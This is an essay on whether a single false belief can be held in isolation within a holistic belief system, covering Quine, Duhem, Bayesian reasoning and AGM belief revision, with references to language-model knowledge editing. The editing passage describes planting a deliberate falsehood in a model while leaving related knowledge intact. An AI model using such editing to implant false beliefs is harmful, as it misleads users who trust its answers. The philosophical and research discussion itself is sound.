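# Can an isolated false belief survive inside a holistic reasoning system?

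## What would it mean for a false belief to be isolated?

To believe something is to take it to be true, and people who hold one belief usually hold others related to it. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris normally also believes that it is in France, that it stands near the Seine and that a visitor from London can get there by train. Holism is the view that beliefs, or the meanings of the sentences that express them, depend on one another in this way. Philosophers have argued for decades about how far the dependence goes.

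Suppose someone gets a reasoner to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and wants its other beliefs to stay the same. Holism makes this difficult. Whether it succeeds depends on two properties that are easily confused. A false belief is isolated when the beliefs around it stay as they were before the reasoner adopted it. It is stable when the reasoner keeps it through further reasoning, challenge and new evidence.

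A false belief can be isolated without being stable, or stable without being isolated. Anna reads in a guidebook that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. She believes it for an afternoon without revising anything else. She still thinks of the tower as French and keeps it on the list for her weekend in Paris. When a friend points this out, she drops the idea. Her false belief was isolated but not stable. Bruno grew up with a father who insisted that engineers had shipped the tower to Rome in the 1950s. Bruno believes that the tower is in Italy, that the one in photographs of Paris is a replica and that French officials lie about it. No photograph will change his mind. His belief is stable but far from isolated. Anna kept the beliefs that later gave her a reason to drop the false one, whereas Bruno had given them up, which suggests why it might be hard for a false belief to be both isolated and stable.

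The question matters in practice for artificial intelligence. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Some of what it learns about the world is wrong or soon out of date. Researchers try to change such information one fact at a time, which they call model editing or knowledge editing. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, counted at least 17 papers on the problem from 2023 alone. The usual aims are to keep a model current, remove sensitive information and fix individual mistakes. An editor picks a subject, a relation and an object (the Space Needle, "is in", London) and adjusts the model until it responds to a prompt containing the subject and relation with the object.

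Hase and colleagues point out that almost all tests of editing methods replace a true answer with a false one. Research on correcting models has therefore produced, partly by accident, many experiments on planted falsehoods. A developer may also want to replace a truth with a falsehood on purpose, without damaging the rest of what the model knows. Someone correcting a model wants the related answers to change too, whereas someone planting an isolated falsehood wants them to stay the same. A related question is whether a capable reasoner could believe one wrong sum, such as 222 + 222 = 555, and get the rest of arithmetic right.

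### The web of belief

The philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian gave the standard picture of how beliefs are connected in a short textbook, *The Web of Belief* (1978). They compare a body of beliefs to a car engine. A good mechanic might learn something from each part separately, but would do better to watch them all run together.

Their main example is a murder with three suspects. Abbott's name is in the register of a respectable hotel, Babbitt's brother-in-law vouches for him, and Cabot has only his own word that he was at a ski meet. An investigator believes that Abbott and Babbitt are innocent and that one of the three is guilty. Then television footage shows Cabot at the ski meet, so the investigator believes he is innocent too. These four beliefs cannot all be true. The weak ones are Babbitt's innocence and the claim that the murderer is among the three. If the investigator gives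 up Babbitt's innocence, he must also give up the belief that the brother-in-law told the truth. Rejecting a belief therefore affects the beliefs that supported it as well as those that follow from it. A reasoner who comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would likewise have to reconsider every map and postcard that placed it in Paris.

The web has an edge and a centre. At the edge Quine and Ullian put observation sentences, such as "the cat is on the mat", on which all witnesses who know the language would agree on the spot. The centre comes from an earlier paper, Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, where highly theoretical statements of physics, logic and ontology occupy it. Quine explains what the metaphor amounts to. A statement is near the edge if, when experience goes against us, we would in practice be likely to revise that statement in particular. (He also held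 that a reasoner could keep any statement by changing enough of the others.)

Quine's example of a statement near the edge is that there are brick houses on Elm Street. The location of the Eiffel Tower surely belongs there too, since it is an ordinary fact that someone in Paris could check by looking, and no science depends on it. It is therefore a promising candidate for an isolated change. Yet even in the Elm Street case, Quine expects us to revise the statement "together with related statements on the same topic", so his web allows small changes but not a change to exactly one belief.

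People do not always live up to this. In *The Web of Belief*, Quine and Ullian grant that a person sometimes keeps assenting to sentences that contradict one another because the contradiction is not obvious. Anna spent her afternoon assenting to such sentences without noticing the contradiction.

### Three kinds of holism

The word "holism" covers three different claims, and each puts a different obstacle in the way of an isolated falsehood.

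Confirmation holism is the view that evidence tests beliefs only in groups. A tourist who believes that the tower is in Rome and can't find it there may drop the belief, or she may conclude that she is in the wrong district or that her map is out of date. The failed search doesn't show which belief is wrong. Quine applied this point to all statements about the external world, though he and Ullian later made an exception for observation sentences, which can usually be tested individually. Because confirmation holism concerns how evidence affects beliefs, it bears mostly on stability. It allows a reasoner to protect a false belief from contrary evidence, and it does not by itself imply that adopting the false belief must change anything else.

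The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines meaning holism as the view that a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the rest. One argument for it starts from confirmation holism. If the meaning of a sentence is the way we would verify it, and we can verify sentences only together, then sentences have meaning only together. Another argument identifies the meaning of a word with all the inferences a speaker draws with it. On either argument, a reasoner who comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome no longer means quite the same by "tower", "Rome" or any other word, so strictly speaking none of the old beliefs survives.

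Every new belief, true or false, fails this standard of isolation, so the standard is useless for studying false ones. The encyclopedia's example is someone who learns that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo, and hardly anyone thinks that this person now means something new by "elephant". Many holists answer that the old and new meanings, though different, are extremely similar. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* defines two rival views. Molecularism ties a meaning to a small part of the web, as "chase" might mean "try to catch", and atomism ties it to no part of the web. The question about the tower requires only that "Rome" and "tower" keep roughly their old meanings, which atomists, molecularists and the holists who appeal to similarity can all accept.

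Holism about having a belief is the claim that a reasoner cannot have one belief without a good many others. The best-known case for it is in Stich (1983), *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. It concerns Mrs T, a real woman whom Stich's family employed, though he idealises her history a little. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and in her sixties she still talked about it in detail. Then she began to lose her memory. Shortly before her death, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated when someone asked what had happened to him, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is.

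Nearly everyone Stich asked said that Mrs T did not believe that McKinley was assassinated. He suggests that we describe a belief partly by the other beliefs connected to it, and by the end Mrs T had almost none of these left. He gives his eight-year-old son's announcement that E = mc² as a milder example. He also warns that intuitions about such cases shift with how the question is framed, and some examples suggest that a belief needs little around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) mentions a person with no chemistry who seems to believe that boron is an element while knowing very little else about it. But that person presumably has some idea of what an element is, whereas Mrs T no longer knew what death is. Nobody has said precisely how much surrounding knowledge is enough.

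Mrs T's case differs from the planted falsehood because she had lost the surrounding beliefs. A reasoner newly persuaded that the tower is in Rome still has all of them, and they point to Paris. Suppose it answers "Rome" when someone asks for the city, but names France as the country, gives directions by way of the Seine and books a hotel in Paris to see the tower. An onlooker could fairly doubt that it believes the tower is in Rome at all, since the case for calling a falsehood a belief gets weaker the more isolated the falsehood is.

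### What "believes" can mean

How serious that doubt is depends on the reasoner. In formal theories, an ideal logical agent's beliefs are the sentences it accepts, including everything that follows from them. This collection is called a belief set. Some theories replace acceptance with credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Behaviour plays no part in either kind of theory, so whether such an agent can isolate a falsehood depends only on logic.

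It is less clear what isolation would mean for people, because philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Quine and Ullian treat it as a disposition, comparable to the charge in a battery. Believing that frozen food thaws on the table consists partly in being disposed to leave it there only when you want it thawed. Many other philosophers think the mind stores beliefs, but they disagree about whether it stores something like sentences or something like maps. The encyclopedia entry on belief illustrates the difference with a mountain. Moving the mountain north on a map immediately changes its distance from the coast and the route from it to the oasis, but rewriting a sentence about its distance from the river leaves every other sentence as it was until someone infers what else must change.

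How easily a false belief about the tower's location can be isolated depends on how a person stores it. If she stores the location as a pin on a map, moving the pin to Rome also moves the tower out of France and away from the Seine, so isolation is close to impossible. If she stores sentences, the false belief is isolated by default, as long as she does not think about it. The map view explains well why so many beliefs seem to change together without effort, while the sentence view more easily explains people like Anna, whose beliefs conflict.

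There is a prior dispute about whether the word "belief" applies to language models at all. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if assuming it has that belief predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) applied this test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They collected 16 different outputs from each model on every case, with 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons.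 The predictions were much less accurate for weak models.

That is decent evidence that a strong model has something steady enough to call a belief about a given question. But all 16 outputs on a case concerned the same unknown, so the experiment does not test whether a model's beliefs about different questions fit together, which is what isolation depends on.

Researchers also disagree about whose beliefs a model expresses. Since a model learns from text by a vast number of authors, some researchers regard it as a simulator of speakers, with beliefs belonging only to whichever speaker it is imitating at the moment. Hase and colleagues point out that this makes editing a model difficult, because it is unclear which speaker's belief the edit changes, and the new fact may not appear when the model imitates someone else. However, further training that rewards truthful and consistent answers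 pushes models towards a single view of the world, though nobody knows how far. Hase and colleagues also consider the view that a model is a kind of database, in which case any inconsistency is the builders' fault. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account between one believer and many, in which the first stage of training teaches a model a range of characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

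Even a single persona may have more than one set of beliefs. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss the idea that a mind belongs to a persona which a model sustains across all its conversations at once. On this view, the conversations are branches of one mind and can contradict each other, much as a person believes different things at different times. Smolin and Wilder measured something close to this by having two models reason about the same case several times and asking repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which stretch of reasoning preceded them.

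What a model says can also differ from what it represents as true. A model playing Aristotle will assert that the Sun goes round the Earth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared several ways of producing such a character. They used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activations whether it represents a statement as true. Instructions in the prompt, examples in the prompt and ordinary finetuning (further training on sample text) changed what the model asserted but mostly didn't change its internal representation. Some other kinds of training did change the representation, in one case by a lot. A model that answers "Rome" may therefore be playing a part. The answer is better evidence of belief if it stays the same when the wording and persona change, and better still if probes also indicate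 that the model represents it as true, although it is an open question whether a belief requires any particular internal state.

### The tower in four sentences

A small formal version of the example makes the requirement of isolation precise. It has four atomic sentences (sentences with no logical parts) and four laws that connect them.

| Sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris |
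| R | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome |
| F | The Eiffel Tower is in France |
| I | The Eiffel Tower is in Italy |

| Law | In symbols |
|---|---|
| What is in Paris is in France | if P, then F |
| What is in Rome is in Italy | if R, then I |
| Nothing is in both cities | not both P and R |
| Nothing is in both countries | not both F and I |

The reasoner starts out believing P and F and disbelieving R and I, then comes to believe R. If this new belief were perfectly isolated, the reasoner's opinions about P, F and I would not change, so it would believe that the tower is in Paris, Rome and France but not in Italy. This breaks two of the laws, because the tower would be in both cities, and in Rome without being in Italy. To stay consistent while keeping its other opinions about the tower, the reasoner would have to give up both laws.

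If it keeps all four laws instead, it has to change its other opinions about the tower. R and the law about Rome imply I. R also rules out P, because nothing is in both cities, and I rules out F, because nothing is in both countries. Logicians call it revision when a reasoner adds a sentence and removes enough old ones to stay consistent. An agent that draws every consequence and tolerates no contradiction cannot strictly isolate R, and can only choose which other beliefs to change. Giving up a law to keep the beliefs about the tower is not obviously the smaller change, because the laws cover other buildings too. A reasoner that no longer accepts that what is in Rome is in Italy has also lost its usual reason for thinking that the Colosseum is in Italy.

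## Can any belief be kept if enough others are changed?

A reasoner that believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will eventually find evidence that it is not. It can then drop the belief, or keep it and change something else. Philosophers of science have long asked whether a reasoner always has that choice, a question that began with physics.

### What a failed prediction refutes

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of a 1906 book, the French physicist Pierre Duhem asked what happens when a physicist sets out to disprove a claim. The physicist uses the claim to derive a prediction, runs the experiment and rejects the claim if the prediction fails. But he never derives the prediction from the disputed claim alone. He also relies on theories about how the instruments work and on much else that he accepts without question, so the test is less strict than the proof by contradiction it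 resembles. Philosophers call these background assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. If H is the disputed claim, A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliaries and O is the prediction, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. If H, A₁, … and Aₙ are all true, then O is true.
2. O is false.
3. So at least one of H, A₁, … and Aₙ is false.

To conclude that H in particular is false, the physicist must also assume that every auxiliary hypothesis is true, which the experiment does not establish.

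One of Duhem's cases concerns the speed of light in water. Newton held that light is a stream of tiny projectiles and that matter attracts and repels them at very short distances. Together with several further assumptions, this implies that light travels faster in water than in air, whereas the wave theory implies the opposite. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds with a rotating mirror and found that light is slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the test, thought that such a result would refute the projectile theory. Duhem thought it showed only that Newton's optics contained a mistake somewhere. Light might still consist of projectiles, and Newton might have been wrong about the forces that water exerts on them. Duhem thought physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had considered it worth the trouble.

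In another case, Henri Poincaré did work out the repair. Otto Wiener had tested Franz Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. The claim implied that bright and dark bands would appear in a certain set-up, and none did. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim survives if this one assumption is changed, so that brightness depends on the average potential energy instead.

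Duhem applied his argument to physics, where every instrument reading depends on theory. He thought testing was logically simpler in a science like physiology. A physiologist who cuts a nerve root to find out whether part of the body stops moving can simply look, though one who uses a thermometer is trusting the physics behind it. Checking where a tower is seems more like the nerve experiment than like an experiment on light rays.

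In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine argued that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs. He applied this to everything we believe, from casual geography to mathematics and logic. We could keep even a statement closely tied to experience by pleading hallucination or by amending a law of logic. It also follows that no statement is safe from revision. Quine mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, which holds that for any statement, either it or its negation is true.

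A false belief can therefore survive contrary evidence, but only if other beliefs change to accommodate that evidence. Bruno kept his belief that the tower is in Rome by deciding that photographs of Paris show a replica. This new belief made the old one stable by making it less isolated.

The argument leaves open how much has to change. Keeping a belief after a single failed prediction requires giving up at least one auxiliary, which may be trivial, such as a belief about this morning's weather. More has to change when the replacement has consequences of its own. If the tower in Paris is a replica, somebody built it and paid for it, and thousands of Parisians watched it go up. Bruno has to explain why none of them mentioned it, so he supposes that officials are lying.

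In 1991 Quine called his original statement of holism needlessly strong, and said that a single test involves only a cluster of sentences just large enough to imply something observable. Sander Verhaegh's *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* argues that Quine changed his emphasis but never gave up the earlier view. Either way, a false belief is easier to isolate if each test involves a smaller cluster. Failing to find the tower in Rome gives someone reason to question their beliefs about maps, eyesight and Italian geography, but hardly any reason to question their beliefs about chemistry.

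### Does a suitable replacement always exist?

In *The duhemian argument*, first published in 1960, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum (1976) objected that logic does not guarantee this much freedom. Suppose that a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A together imply O, and O turns out to be false. Someone who wants H to help explain what happened needs new auxiliaries, A′, such that H and A′ together imply not-O. Grünbaum points out that logic alone does not ensure that a non-trivial A′ exists, so the defender of H has to find one in each case. A′ must be non-trivial because adding "if H, then not-O" would always let H imply not-O but would explain nothing.

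Verhaegh describes an example that Grünbaum used in 1962. Even after people drink ordinary buttermilk and stay well, a stubborn scientist could keep asserting the hypothesis "Ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans" by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean what everyone else means by "arsenic". Grünbaum thought this left Quine with a dilemma, because the claim that every hypothesis can be saved is false if changes of meaning are not allowed, and true but uninteresting if they are.

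Quine replied in a letter that same year, accepting that his thesis, as he had used it, was "probably trivial" and saying he had not put it forward as interesting in itself. He also did not mind if someone saved a law by changing a meaning, because he doubted that anyone could distinguish a change of meaning from a change of belief about the facts.

This was a reasonable answer for Quine, who in 1951 was arguing against the idea that some statements are true purely because of what they mean, but it doesn't help someone who wants to keep a particular false belief. A reasoner could keep the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" by using "Rome" as a name for the capital of France, but the sentence would then express a true belief, and the false one would be gone. Changing the rules of logic has a similar problem. Quine later wrote that someone who tries to deny the law of non-contradiction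 only changes the subject.

However, Grünbaum requires H to help explain the surprising result, which is more than a stubborn reasoner needs. Someone who only wants to keep believing H without contradiction can give up one auxiliary and leave the result unexplained. For example, a tourist who cannot find the tower in Rome may decide that her directions must be wrong without knowing how. She can do this whenever the prediction depended on the auxiliary she gives up.

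Whether someone should keep a belief by changing others is a separate question from whether she can, since logic permits many revisions that no sensible person would make. *Duhem's Thesis, Observationality, and Justification* (1975) asks whether new auxiliary hypotheses always make it possible to defend a theory reasonably, which is much harder than defending it consistently. Larry Laudan's essay *Demystifying Underdetermination* makes a similar distinction. Laudan accepts that logic does not dictate which belief to give up, but he rejects the conclusion some philosophers and sociologists drew from this, that evidence cannot settle scientific disputes and social forces must do so instead. In his view, they took that conclusion for granted without a plausible argument for it.

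Verhaegh discusses Elliott Sober's example of a pregnancy test. A woman who gets a surprising result may reasonably suspect that it is one of the test's occasional errors. But it would be unreasonable for her to conclude from this one result that the test is less reliable than she had thought, because finding that out takes a different experiment. Verhaegh replies on Quine's behalf that Quine's thesis is only about what logic rules out, and logic doesn't rule out her drawing that conclusion.

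Duhem and Quine agreed that logic is not the only guide, and Duhem called the other guide good sense. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory of light for years with one correction after another, while Augustin Fresnel kept producing experiments that favoured the wave theory. Biot gave up after Foucault's measurement. Logic did not compel him to, but Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense. Quine recommended keeping the whole system simple and changing as little of it as possible, though he saw no hope of turning this advice into a mechanical procedure. Neither could say how far confidence in each belief should fall when a prediction fails.

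### How the blame divides

A reasoner with a credence in each belief can use probability theory to work out how to divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and an auxiliary assumption. Under Bayes' rule, each possibility gains or loses credence according to how strongly it predicted the evidence. The philosopher Jon Dorling used the rule this way in 1979, and Michael Strevens derived a simple formula for an important case in 2001.

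Suppose Carla believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and climbs a hill overlooking the whole city to see it. Her credence that the tower is in Rome is 0.9. Her credence that the air is clear enough to see it is only 0.6, because the morning looks hazy, and she regards the two questions as independent. She sees no tower. That would be impossible if the tower were in Rome and the air were clear, but certain otherwise, because either haze would hide the tower or there would be no tower to see.

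| Tower in Rome? | Air clear? | Credence before | Chance of seeing no tower | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.36 | 1 | 0.78 |
| No | Yes | 0.06 | 1 | 0.13 |
| No | No | 0.04 | 1 | 0.09 |

The observation rules out the first row. The other three add up to 0.46, so Carla divides each by 0.46 to make the total 1 again. Her credence that the tower is in Rome falls from 0.9 to about 0.78, while her credence that the air is clear falls from 0.6 to about 0.13. She remains fairly confident of a falsehood and decides that the haze is thicker than it looked. The calculation would be the same if the core belief were true, so this is not wishful thinking.

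The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives Strevens's formula, which covers cases where the evidence counts against the core belief only by ruling out the combination of core and auxiliary. If the two are independent, with credences P(h) and P(a), the new credence in the core is

P(h) × (1 − P(a)) / (1 − P(a) × P(h)).

The core belief loses little credence when it starts high and the auxiliary starts low, and at a credence of exactly 1 it would lose none. It can lose much more when the auxiliary is well supported. If Carla had first noticed that she could see hills on the far side of the city, her credence in clear air might have been 0.99, and her credence that the tower is in Rome would then have dropped to about 0.08.

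*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) returns to the historical case Dorling had analysed three years earlier. Astronomers had observed that the Moon seemed to be speeding up very slowly. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and scientists celebrated. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in the calculation. The same observation now counted against the theory, yet scientists treated it as a minor embarrassment. They kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to affect the result much.

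Dorling gave Newton's theory a credence of 0.9 and the auxiliary a credence of 0.6, the same numbers as in Carla's case. But the credence in Newton's theory fell only to 0.897, while the credence in the auxiliary fell to about 0.003. The result differs from Carla's because the rival hypotheses differ. Carla should expect not to see the tower if it is not in Rome, but the Moon's behaviour would still have been puzzling if Newton's theory were false, because most of the serious alternatives did not predict it either. Dorling estimated that rivals able to explain it without help had only about 2 per cent of the credence that scientists gave to all the rivals together.

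The next table shows the credences in the core and the auxiliary after the failed prediction, from three starting points. The middle column follows Carla's case, and the last column uses Dorling's 2 per cent.

| Core and auxiliary before | After, if rivals to the core all predict the evidence | After, if only 2 per cent of rivals do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.78 and 0.13 | 0.897 and 0.003 |
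| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.13 and 0.78 | 0.56 and 0.07 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.08 and 0.91 | 0.75 and 0.17 |

In the middle column, whichever belief starts out weaker loses more credence. In the last column, the core loses little credence even when the auxiliary started out more credible. Dorling concludes that the most probable belief does not necessarily lose the least, and that how well the alternatives account for the evidence matters far more. He admits that his starting credences are guesses about what nineteenth-century scientists would have bet, but the pattern holds even when they change a lot.

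The belief that the tower is in Rome lacks the protection that Newton's theory had, because it has an obvious rival. The belief that the tower is in Paris predicts the photographs, the street maps and the tower's absence from the Roman skyline. Dorling thinks Marx's theory was in a similar position. It predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, while rival theories made a long-run improvement more or less certain, so the improvement damaged Marx's theory badly. Any false belief that competes with a well-known truth has the same problem, and has to rely on a high starting credence and on auxiliaries that were already doubtful.

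### When is it rational to invent an excuse?

Carla already had doubts about the haze, but people also protect beliefs by thinking up new, unconfirmed claims to accommodate awkward evidence. Philosophers call these ad hoc auxiliary hypotheses. They have a bad reputation, but one led to the discovery of Neptune. Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. In 1845 Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated that the pull of an unseen planet would explain the difference, and astronomers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier then proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's orbit was also slightly off. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it.

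Gershman argues that the form of these two hypotheses does not distinguish the good one from the bad one. An ad hoc hypothesis is one that had a low probability beforehand and predicts the evidence very well. Whether it is a good one depends entirely on those two quantities. Le Verrier could therefore have reasoned rationally about Vulcan and still reached a false belief, which he kept until he died.

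According to Gershman, inventing auxiliaries is rational if the reasoner starts with strong confidence in the core belief, expects only a few of the possible auxiliaries to have much probability, and expects those few to predict the evidence almost with certainty. When the surprising observation comes, the auxiliaries that don't fit it lose nearly all their credence, which is the only reason the remaining ones look tailor-made. Carla's case shows why the near-certainty matters. If haze would have hidden the tower only half the time, her credence that it is in Rome would have fallen to 0.64 instead of 0.78.

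Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. Laura Schulz and Jessica Sommerville found that when four-year-olds saw a cause work only some of the time, they inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than that it worked at random. In an experiment by Dorfman and colleagues, including Gershman, people chose between two mines to find gold. In one condition, a tycoon sometimes replaced a mine's contents with gold, and in another, a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. People knew this could happen, but not on which turns. They learned more from finding rocks in the tycoon condition, because they could attribute rocks to the bandit but not to the tycoon. They also showed a general bias towards good news.

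Gershman acknowledges that people almost certainly do not carry out exact Bayesian calculations, and that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings. A proper test would measure in advance which hypotheses someone is considering, how probable each one seems to them and what each predicts. Nobody had done that systematically when he wrote. His argument still establishes that a person who clings to a belief against the evidence is not necessarily being irrational.

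Sometimes, though, keeping a belief this way is irrational because the assumptions it requires are too improbable together. Conspiracy theories tend to need a chain of excuses, each supported by the next. Gershman's example is Holocaust denial. Someone who says that Europe's missing Jews emigrated has to explain why the immigration figures disagree, and if the figures are fake, why anyone faked them. The joint credence of such a chain falls quickly as excuses are added. Suppose that keeping the Eiffel Tower in Rome requires five independent assumptions, each with a credence of 0.1, so that their joint credence is one in 100,000. If the same evidence would be certain with the tower in Paris, even a reasoner who started out 90 per cent sure of Rome should end up with a credence below one in 10,000.

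It is also irrational to use an excuse once and then forget it, because a belief adopted to protect a false one has consequences that can be checked, like any other belief. If Carla blames the haze, she should expect not to see other distant landmarks either. If she then reads the time on a church clock across the city, she has to give up the excuse and, with it, most of her confidence in Rome.

Distrust of the source is one kind of auxiliary that avoids the long chain, because it explains away many pieces of evidence at once. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two fictional studies, one indicating that it deters crime and one that it does not, and each side became more convinced of its own view. Later work by Jern and colleagues showed that this can be rational for readers who suspect researchers of bias. A study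 that contradicts such a reader's view makes the bias seem more likely, which can strengthen the reader's view.

Bruno's belief that French officials lie about the tower works the same way. This one suspicion lets him explain away every brochure, map and museum label, so it can keep his false belief stable for a long time. But he also learned from official sources how tall the tower is, when it opened and what it costs to go up. If he takes his suspicion seriously, he has to become less sure of those facts too.

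## What does minimal-change revision predict when a falsehood is accepted?

Quine advised changing as little as possible but did not expect anyone to turn that advice into a procedure. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) went part of the way toward one in *On the logic of theory change*. Their theory, known as AGM after their initials, describes how an ideal reasoner adds a sentence to its beliefs, or removes one, while changing the rest as little as it can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the subject grew out of programmers' need for ways to update databases and philosophers' interest in what makes a change of belief rational.

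AGM theory assumes that the reasoner accepts the new sentence and describes what happens to the reasoner's other beliefs. It applies directly to a planted falsehood because it doesn't depend on whether the new sentence is true.

### Adding and removing beliefs

The theory represents a reasoner's beliefs as a belief set, K, which contains everything that follows from it. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of a set of sentences A. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that a belief set contains what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have worked it out.

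A reasoner can change a belief set in three ways. Expansion, written K + p, adds the sentence p and everything that then follows. It removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes enough sentences that p no longer follows from what remains, and adds nothing. Revision, written K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough old sentences to keep the result consistent.

Expansion is enough when the new sentence is compatible with the old beliefs, as when a reasoner with no opinion about the tower's lifts learns that it has some. It fails badly when a reasoner that places the tower in Paris accepts that it is in Rome. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so the expanded set would contain the whole language, including the claim that the tower is made of cheese. Something has to go first. The Levi identity expresses this by building revision out of the other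 two operations, with ¬p standing for the negation of p:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

To accept R, the sentence that the tower is in Rome, the reasoner first gives up the belief that the tower is not in Rome, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. This step is called contraction. The reasoner then has no opinion on whether the tower is in Rome until it adds R, a step called expansion. Only the contraction is difficult. Gärdenfors (1992) explains in *Belief Revision* that logic fully determines the result of an expansion but leaves several possible results for a contraction.

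### The eight postulates

Gärdenfors justifies minimal change by arguing that information takes effort to acquire, so a reasoner should not lose any unnecessarily. He calls this informational economy. Measuring how much information a change loses proved hard, and AGM theory instead has eight postulates, which are conditions that any rational revision should meet. In the table, ∈ means "is in", ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∧ means "and".

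| Postulate | In symbols | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result is a belief set |
| 2. Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The reasoner believes the new sentence |
| 3. Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | It adds nothing that expansion would not add |
| 4. Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K + p ⊆ K ∗ p | If its old beliefs do not rule out p, it gives up none of them |
| 5. Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | It ends up with a contradiction only if p is one |
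| 6. Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the new sentence makes no difference |
| 7. Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Accepting p and q together adds nothing beyond accepting p and then adding q |
| 8. Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q is still possible after accepting p, accepting both together loses nothing that accepting p and adding q would keep |

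Success is the most controversial of the six basic postulates because it makes the reasoner accept any sentence it is given. *Belief revision and rational inference* (Freund and Lehmann, 1994) states the assumption behind it, that the reasoner has some good reason to trust the new information more than the old beliefs it conflicts with. Other models drop this assumption. In Makinson's screened revision, for instance, the reasoner rejects anything that contradicts a protected core of beliefs. Such models help answer whether a falsehood is accepted in the first place, whereas Success assumes that it is.

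Four of the postulates express minimal change. Inclusion prevents the reasoner from picking up extra beliefs, and Vacuity prevents it from dropping beliefs when the new claim doesn't conflict with them. Superexpansion and Subexpansion apply the same idea to a pair of sentences. Suppose a reasoner has accepted that the tower is in Rome and does not rule out that engineers shipped it there. Accepting both claims at once must then give it the same beliefs as accepting the first and simply adding the second. Camargo (*Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, 2026) notes that Inclusion and Vacuity are special cases of Superexpansion and Subexpansion.

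But Inclusion and Vacuity do not constrain a reasoner that already believes the opposite of p. Inclusion limits its new beliefs to K + p, which in this case contains every sentence, and Vacuity does not apply. Freund and Lehmann call a revision severe when the new sentence contradicts the old beliefs, as it always does when a falsehood replaces a known truth, and mild when it doesn't. They observe that in severe cases the postulates do not seem to make the reasoner keep as many of its old beliefs as it can.

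### Four ways to put the tower in Rome

The choice is easier to see in a short list of sentences than in an infinite belief set. Suppose a reasoner explicitly holds five sentences: that the tower is in Paris, and the four laws from the earlier example. The Paris law is that if the tower is in Paris, it is in France, and the Rome law is that if the tower is in Rome, it is in Italy. The one-city law is that the tower is not in both cities, and the one-country law is that it is not in both countries. The belief that the tower is in France is not on the list but follows from it.

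These sentences rule out Rome in two ways. "In Paris" and the one-city law rule it out directly. "In Paris" and the other three laws also rule it out, because a tower in Paris is in France, a tower in Rome is in Italy, and the tower cannot be in both countries.

To accept R consistently, the reasoner has to break both routes. "In Paris" is part of each, so dropping that sentence is enough. A reasoner that keeps it must drop the one-city law to break the direct route and one of the other three laws to break the longer route. The list therefore has exactly four maximal subsets consistent with the tower being in Rome.

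| Sentences dropped | Where the reasoner then places the tower |
|---|---|
| "In Paris" | Rome and Italy, but not Paris or France |
| One-city law and Paris law | Paris, Rome and Italy, but not France |
| One-city law and Rome law | Paris, Rome and France, but not Italy |
| One-city law and one-country law | Paris, Rome, France and Italy |

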